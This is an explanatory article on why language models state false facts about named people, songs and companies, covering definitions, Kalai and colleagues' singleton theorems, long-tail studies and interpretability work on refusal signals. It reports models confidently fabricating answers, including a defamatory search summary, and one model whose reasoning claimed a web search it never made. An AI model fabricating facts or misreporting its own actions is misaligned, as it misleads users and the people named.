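# Hallucinated Facts About Named Entities in Language-Model Answers, and What Abstention and Citation Do About Them

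## What is a hallucinated fact about a named person, song or company?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which record label issued "Tin Harbour Lights", a 1983 single by a duo named the Ostler Twins. In this invented example, the label was Pellwick Records, which pressed a few hundred copies, and only a handful of web pages mention the record. The chatbot runs on a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It may answer "Pellwick Records", or it may name, in the same assured tone, a label that had nothing to do with the record. Researchers call the second kind of answer a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

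An entity-lookup question like this has three parts. The entity is the named thing (the single), the attribute is what the person wants to know about it (the issuing label), and the value is the answer (Pellwick Records). Databases store facts in the same form. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as Albert Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879. An answer can get any of the three parts wrong. The model may describe another record with the same title, give the distributor instead of the label, or name the wrong label. The single also belongs to what researchers call the long tail, the many entities that each appear only rarely in a model's training text.

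### Five possible outcomes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer, such as "I don't know". Those categories are enough for marking a test, but a reader deciding whether to rely on a reply needs two more, one for correct answers that are unsupported and one for answers that nobody can check.

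| Outcome | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | The model answers "Pellwick Records", which it learned from a discography | No |
| Correct by luck | The model answers "Pellwick Records" only because the name suits a small label of the time | Yes, unsupported |
| False | The model answers "Corran Records", another invented label | Yes |
| Impossible to verify | Asked who sang the uncredited backing vocal, the model names a singer, and no surviving source settles the matter | Yes, if the model presents it as fact |
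| Abstention | The model replies that it does not know | No |

Researchers do not agree on all of these verdicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with the material in the user's request. It treats factuality, meaning whether an answer is true, as a separate matter, so a true answer can be a hallucination and a false one need not be. In the paper's example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 this answer was wrong, because Paris had held the Games, but it was consistent with the training text. Similarly, if a fan page in the training text had wrongly credited the single to Corran Records and the model repeated this, the answer would be a factual error but not a hallucination under this definition. OpenAI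 uses the word for plausible but false statements, which excludes unsupported answers that happen to be true. The broader definition, false or unsupported, covers those answers as well as false ones, and seems more useful to a reader who has only the answer to go on.

It has the practical drawback that support is much harder to observe than truth. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, for the usual question sets that models answer without documents, nobody has generally established that all the answers occur in a given model's training text. Such tests can therefore show that an answer is wrong without showing whether the model had anything to base it on.

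The definition is also limited to what a model "presents as fact". In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, human annotators counted a wrong answer that expressed doubt as an error but not a hallucination. Under that rule, the wrong answer "Corran Records, but I am not sure" would count only as an error. The annotators treated a vague appeal to what "many people believe" as a hallucination.

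*HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications, which are unverifiable and have no basis in real-world knowledge. Bang and colleagues illustrate fabrication with an example in which a model is asked to describe Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and describes its collection of novels.

### Why a lucky answer is still a problem

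If the model names Pellwick Records by luck, the reader ends up with a true belief but cannot tell this answer from the model's wrong guesses. Suppose the model picks one of ten labels that would all suit the record, with nothing else to go on. Over many such questions, it will be right about one time in ten. A reader who happens to check a lucky answer will then trust the other guesses more than is warranted.

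Philosophers have long distinguished between people who know something and people who guess it correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies theories of knowledge to language models, cites Robert Nozick's view that a lucky guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses Ernest Sosa's similar distinction between success through competence and success by luck, and concludes that people should not rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a reply in which every statement is correct but which the model reached through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data.

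*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) shows how many lucky guesses a count of correct answers can hide. The model, Qwen3-32B, saw a small table of candidates with one decisive field missing. The instructions explained that missing meant unknown and allowed one request to look the field up. Each table was consistent with two possible values for the field, one that would make the model's answer right and one that would make it wrong. In 21 of the 64 cases where the missing field mattered, the model gave a firm answer without support. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. Grading only for correctness would have counted 54 of the 64 answers as good, although only 43 had evidence behind them. When an automatic rule then supplied the missing field in the 21 cases, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven lucky ones, which now had support.

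These puzzles were artificial and involved no real people or songs, and the rate is weak evidence about other models. In a related test of 512 responses, Gemma 4 looked up the missing field every time. The design does generalize, however. The visible information was the same whether the guess was right or wrong, so a reader could not have detected a wrong guess from the answer.

### Real cases

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025 (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters could have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard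 Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's doesn't match the letters. In genetics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to represent the variation among many genomes in one graph (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024).

In the other well-known case, from the earlier preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January instead of abstaining. The true date is in autumn. Any one of these answers would have looked like a fact the model had stored, and only the repetition shows that it was guessing. The team also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with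 three different years, all of them wrong.

One wrong value can also make the rest of an answer wrong. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a question about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and based its explanation on the wrong physics. The explanation was internally consistent, and a non-expert might well have believed it.

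The models in the PGGB and birthday cases are no longer the newest, and error rates vary widely between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared statements from 20 models with reference data. The contradiction rate ranged from 2.0 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Some errors were near misses. One model gave Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986, where the reference data has 11 May 1989.

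### Common kinds of error

The most detailed breakdown comes from the FactNet project. Shen and colleagues took 2,000 facts from their collection, a quarter each on dates, relations, quantities and places, turned them into questions, and put them to GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B without any supporting documents. Both models date from 2024, so the figures describe systems more than two years old. The false answers fell into these groups:

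| Kind of error | Share of false answers | What it would look like for the single |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion with a related or similarly named entity | 34% | The label of another duo called the Ostler Brothers |
| Substitution of one date for another | 28% | The year of a reissue in place of 1983 |
| Distorted value | 24% | 5,000 copies in place of a few hundred |
| Fabrication with no clear source | 14% | A label that never existed |

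Shen and colleagues do not split these shares by model, and the shares partly reflect the choice of questions, since a set with fewer dates would have produced fewer wrong dates. The error rates by type of fact do not depend on how many questions of each type the set contains. On English questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 34.2 per cent of dates, 31.7 per cent of relations between people and organisations, and 12.8 per cent of places. The question of who issued a single is about a relation, so it belongs to one of the two types with the highest error rates.

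Confusing one entity with another can cause harm. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million over an AI-generated search summary that he said falsely identified him as a sex offender. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Global News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* reported in August 2026 that he had ended the suit.

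### Where an answer comes from

A model acquires what it can recall in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting the next word. No one labels the sentences as true or false; as OpenAI puts it, the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. The trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the training text stated many times that Pellwick issued "Tin Harbour Lights", the model will put most of the probability on Pellwick after the words "Tin Harbour Lights was issued by". If the text stated this once or never, the model will spread the probability over names that sound right, and will still produce one of them. A model can learn spelling from patterns shared by many words, but it can learn a birthday or the label of an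 obscure single only if the text contains that fact.

In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies, have people or programs rate its output, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The model can learn to reply "I don't know" during this stage. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone after both stages.

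Retrieval is the alternative to relying on the model's weights. Before the model answers, the system searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model can then take the label's name from a discography page, which supports the answer even if the model never learned the fact in training. But the page has to be about the right entity, and by MacIsaac's account, the Google summary used information about the wrong one.

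The last concept is calibration, the agreement between confidence and results. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure. Similarly, a well-calibrated language model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it guessed a random day for every birthday, with a confidence of 1 in 365, it would be almost perfectly calibrated even though nearly all its answers would be wrong.

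### When is it worth answering?

Confidence becomes useful once there is a rule for acting on it. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let an error cost L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this quantity is above zero. That means p must exceed (1 − p) × L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (1 + L) > L, and therefore

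p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. A system should answer if its probability of being right is above this threshold and abstain if it is below. Kalai and colleagues use four penalties in their experiments. The last column of the table below shows the average score for answering the question about the single when the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold L/(1+L) | Average score from answering at 60% |
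|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a test counts only correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Some benchmarks report a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

No single value of L suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A fan settling an argument about "Tin Harbour Lights" might accept a threshold of 50 per cent, while a lawyer tracing who owns the recording would want one well above 90 per cent.

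The rule also depends on p being the real chance of being right. A model that assigns 95 per cent confidence to answers that are correct only 60 per cent of the time will keep answering at a penalty of 9 and lose an average of 3 points per question.

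## Why do models get rare facts wrong even when their training text is correct?

Some false answers repeat errors in the training text, but others would occur even if the text were entirely correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained only on true statements still makes false ones about facts that follow no pattern. The error rate depends on how many of those facts appear exactly once in the training text. The proof covers pretrained models under idealized conditions, so it is more useful for understanding how these errors arise than for predicting how many a finished chatbot will make.

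### Judging statements and generating them

The argument starts from a task that seems easier than writing: labeling statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are true and of the kind found in the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. If there are |E| possible false statements, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise.

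Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that the rule labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their share of the training distribution.

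The rule can mislabel a false statement as valid, but only when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so a mislabelled one turns up more than twice as often in the model's output as in the pile. The rule can also mislabel a true statement as invalid because the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns the right total probability to the statements below the threshold. The true statements among them account for at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together, and false statements account for the rest of that total. The factor of two appears here as well, because true statements make up only half of the pile.

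Suppose that 1,000 labels could have issued "Tin Harbour Lights" and that the model has learned nothing about which one did. It gives each label a probability of 1/1,000, just below the threshold of 1/999, so the rule classifies every statement as invalid. Half the statements in the pile are true, so the misclassification rate is 50 per cent. Doubling this and subtracting 1/999 gives a lower bound of 99.9 per cent. The model's actual error rate when it names a label is 999 in 1,000, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

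A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that makes up only part of the training text, so δ is large and the bound is weak. A pretrained model, however, should have a small δ. Whenever δ is not zero, scaling the above-threshold probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and pretraining consists of making such improvements.

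### Facts that follow no pattern

Theorem 3 puts a number on the errors that a pretrained model makes about facts such as birthdays, which it cannot work out from patterns. In its setting, every question has a set of possible answers, and chance alone decides which is correct, independently of all other questions. The training text consists of N statements, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with an abstention. A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method yields a model for which

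error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

The bound would hold even for a model that had memorized every statement in its training text, singletons included, because the errors come from questions that the text never answers. Singletons are evidence of how common those questions are.

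The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species. If we remove one sighting at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its species appears nowhere else on the list. By the same reasoning, the next bird has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. For a language model, it is the probability that the answer to the next question never appeared in the training text.

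In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that training gives no information about the answer to such a question, so we can treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training ended. The labelling rule is already fixed by then, so on average it does no better than a coin toss and misclassifies half of the missing mass. Doubling that, as Theorem 1 requires, gives the entire missing mass.

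They also describe a simple method that nearly achieves the bound, so no calibrated method can do much better. It memorizes every answer in the text and guesses at random on other questions, abstaining as often as the text does.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements about which label issued which record, 20 per cent of them are singletons, and each record could have come from any of 1,000 labels. Then 2/|E| is 2/999, or 0.2 percentage points, and the sample-size term is 1.5 points. Subtracting both from 20 per cent gives the model an error rate of at least 18.3 per cent, less δ. The simple memorizing method would have an error rate of at most 20.1 per cent.

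The amount of text makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same singleton rate and number of labels.

| Training statements (N) | Sample-size term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 241.7 points | None (the result is below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 8.0% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.3% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.6% |

With 1,000 training statements, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it rules out no error rate. The bound becomes positive at about 315,000 statements. Real training sets are far larger, so the theorem's weak points are its other assumptions.

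### Do the assumptions hold?

Record labels are less random than the theorem requires. A Jamaican ska single from 1964 could have come from relatively few labels, and a model that has learned this can narrow the choice without any text about the record. If such clues gave the right answer to a quarter of the unseen questions, the error rate in the example would fall from about 20 to about 15 per cent. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found signs of such guessing when they tested models on PopQA, their set of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, apparently by using clues in names. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a colour.

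*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that when some unseen statements are more plausible than others, a model that draws on the plausible ones produces new truths as well as falsehoods. It produces them in equal numbers if each plausible statement has an even chance of being true. In the paper's experiments with chemical formulas and DNA sequences, a higher share of singletons in the training data led to more correct new results. A high singleton rate should therefore produce some correct guesses about record labels along with the errors.

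False references to books and articles are harder to explain this way. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat references in many places, so few should be singletons. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which Theorem 3 extends, Kalai and Vempala (2023) concluded that this statistical cause would not often produce false references. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound allows for other causes. They attribute the invented references to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

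A trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it, makes some errors however much text it learns from. Suppose one sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another begins the same way but with "He". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it treats both sentences alike and gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

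This explanation is plausible, but it does not predict how many errors a given model will make. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, come closer. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked the 8,913 references they received against publication databases. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of publications on the topic. Across 16 models of known size, these two factors explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Within single model families the figure was 74 to 94 per cent, although each family had only three to six models. The models refused only one of the 912 requests.

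Smith and colleagues suggest that a model without enough capacity to store all its facts separately stores them in overlapping form, and that interference from other facts then keeps it from recalling one it learned weakly. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a related result about limited memory. Even with perfect data and ideal training, the most efficient use of the memory is to give high confidence to some false statements rather than to forget facts or abstain. The proof draws on the Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a list that never rejects an item on the list but occasionally accepts one that is not. Their setting is also idealized, but the result adds a cause of error that remains even when the training text answers every question.

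The most important assumption in practice is that the model has only been pretrained. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which increases δ and weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues accept this and expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1. In a talk, Kalai's coauthor Santosh Vempala saw no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucination. The theorem therefore gives a starting level of error, which later training may or may not remove.

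### Experiments that control the singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying how often each fact appeared in training data. A statement that appears only once is usually called a "monofact". They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theory allows this gap because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

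They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. To make the models overconfident, they also repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. This cut hallucination by about 40 per cent in the smallest T5 model but increased it in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8 to 10 per cent.

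The experiments therefore support the link between singletons and errors, but the proposed remedy looks less dependable. All the models were very small by current standards. Adam Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments test, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### How often the training text mentions a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in real training text mention both the entity in a quiz question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

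People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the selected questions that had originally had many such documents. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between document count and accuracy, because the questions stayed the same while the training text changed.

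PopQA, which measures popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, showed a similar pattern. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, Mallen and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15 per cent correctly, one with 20 billion 16 per cent, and GPT-3 19 per cent. Accuracy rose with model size mainly on popular entities. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reported the same decline from popular to obscure entities in GPT-4, which correctly answered only 48 per cent of general questions about the popular ones.

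Kandpal and colleagues estimated from trends like these that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) wrote short questions about little-known facts in their own fields, such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. They kept 39 questions and asked most models each one four times. Some results are below, where "effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

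| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (one run) | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
| o3 | 85.9% | 14.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 84.0% | 14.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 41.0% | 56.4% | 2.6% |

These figures are weak evidence about the long tail as a whole. The question set is so small that one question is worth 2.6 percentage points. The team also thinks the set is easier than SimpleQA, the established benchmark it is modelled on, because a question qualified if a single model had got it wrong. The strongest models answered most of the questions correctly but hardly ever abstained, so nearly all of their other answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini at low effort gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but only half as many wrong ones. In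 about 40 per cent of its responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned a web search that the model had not made.

*LMEnt* (2025), which follows individual facts through pretraining, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter. Accuracy was higher for facts whose entities appeared together under their explicit names.

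### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it failed to recall the fact when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and more than 4 million answers from 13 models. One of the facts is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they give it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either continues the passage or answers a question placed at its end. They count the fact as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either task.

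Recall is a stricter test, in which the model has to answer four questions without seeing the passage and get each one right more than half the time. Two questions ask for the fact in the order the passage gives it (where did Oasis first play?), and two ask for it in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without a reasoning stage, however, strong models of this kind failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent. The difference between rare and popular facts was mostly one of recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were as follows:

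| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall exists because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude guessable facts. The comparison between rare and popular pages is more convincing because the same definitions apply to both. Reverse questions provide further evidence. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts in the original order and 74 per cent in reverse. When models could choose from a list, reverse questions were generally no harder, so the models had stored the link between band and club but had trouble producing it unaided.

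Reasoning helped mainly with facts that models had stored. Models trained to reason used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Because the questions needed no chain of deductions, Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact. Larger models do not necessarily recall better. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

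Calling a fact "stored" may also be too simple. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks, so a model may be able to recall the fact for one kind of request but not for another.

The results also come entirely from Wikipedia, where even the least-viewed pages describe things that somebody thought worth an article. A record like "Tin Harbour Lights", mentioned on a handful of web pages, is much more obscure. It is quite possible that the model never stored its label, in which case more reasoning is unlikely to produce it.

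## Why does a model answer when it does not recognise the name?

A model that never learned who issued "Tin Harbour Lights" could still reply that it does not know, provided an internal signal marks the title as unfamiliar. Researchers have found such signals in several models. The signals arise while the model processes the name, before it starts to answer, and they influence whether it answers. However, they track whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the fact in question, and even an accurate signal is often too weak to stop an answer.

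### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each one, such as a song's artist, album, year and genre. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

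A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal record for every word. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this record into thousands of signals, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each signal was active on known and unknown names. A few were active almost exclusively on one group, and the same signals distinguished known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs. In Gemma 2 2B, one signal is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The signals that separated the groups best were in the middle layers.

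The signals often fail to identify unfamiliar names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name signal was active for 53 per cent of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name signal was active for 6, 22 and 13 per cent, respectively. Some of the titles may also belong to older songs, which could explain some of these failures.

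To find out whether the signals affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened each one while the model processed a name. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal made refusals slightly rarer. The model had declined to say anything about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when this signal was strengthened. When the team altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-name signal, refusals became much rarer.

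Gemma 2 2B does not recognise the player Leo Barnhorst, and without intervention it answered that he was born in Berlin. Moderately strengthening its unknown-name signal made it reply that it had no access to such personal details. A stronger signal is not always better, because at higher settings the model began to call him a professional soccer player or change his surname.

The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama 3.1 8B strengthening the known-name signal did not reduce refusals. Even so, post-training seems to have connected refusal to familiarity signals that were already there. The team found these signals in models that had only been pretrained, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat versions.

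The signals also affect how a model looks up facts. Attention heads in later layers copy information from one word's position to another. For the song "Boombastic", one such head in Gemma 2 2B brings up "Jamaican" and "reggae". These heads draw more on the name when the entity is known, and strengthening the unknown-name signal makes them draw on it less. The model then has less information about the entity, but it can still produce a plausible answer from the rest of the question. Asking the model whether it is sure it knows an entity doesn't help much, because it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

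### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, refusal appears to be the default. If the model is only continuing the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it adds "pickleball", a reasonable guess about a person it has no information on. When a user asks the assistant the same thing, it apologises and replies that it can find no record of him. Anthropic researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" signals that are active at the start of nearly every conversation. Signals for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. The name Michael Jordan instead activates known-name signals, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "basketball".

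The researchers tested this account by changing the signals directly. Strengthening the known-name signals in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, including chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model give a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But strengthening the unknown-name signals did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be much larger than any that occur naturally. The account is therefore probably incomplete, and it is based on a few questions put to one model.

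Two of the model's answers suggest why a familiar name can be riskier than an unfamiliar one. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not name one. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name signals, though less strongly than Jordan's. These signals suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his, so it guessed one from the right field. When the researchers weakened the signals enough, the model refused.

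The same thing could happen with music. If the Ostler Twins were famous for one hit, their name alone might stop a model from refusing to answer. If the model had never learned which record label released their other singles, it would then name a plausible one.

A test of four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters shows more systematically that a model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names each for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal state distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even for the smallest model. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for 19. Many wrong answers identified the athlete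 correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The marking was strict and counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but under a looser standard the figures still ranged from 6 to 33.

These models also made almost no use of their ability to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Two-thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented, yet the 2,520 answers about athletes included only two refusals and one hedged reply. A model may have an accurate signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer if its training has not linked that signal to abstention.

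### How the push to answer wins

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice between answering and abstaining at the moment before the reply begins. At that point, the model has a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come first. Some tokens typically open an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and the team treated all others as opening an answer. They defined the margin as

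margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token.

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it. On average, the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The team measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin's mean AUROC was 0.811. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The models therefore had a good deal of information about which questions they could not answer. But 27 per cent of unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11 per cent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent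 in Gemma 3 4B.

To find the components responsible for the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head and every MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each word's position separately. A dial at 1 (open) leaves its component unchanged, and a dial at 0 (closed) switches it off. With the model's own weights fixed, they first trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then ran two more rounds from those settings, one with added pressure to open every dial and one with added pressure to close every dial. Dials on irrelevant components opened in the first of these rounds and closed in the second. The team classed a component as promoting answers if its dial stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed closed under pressure to open.

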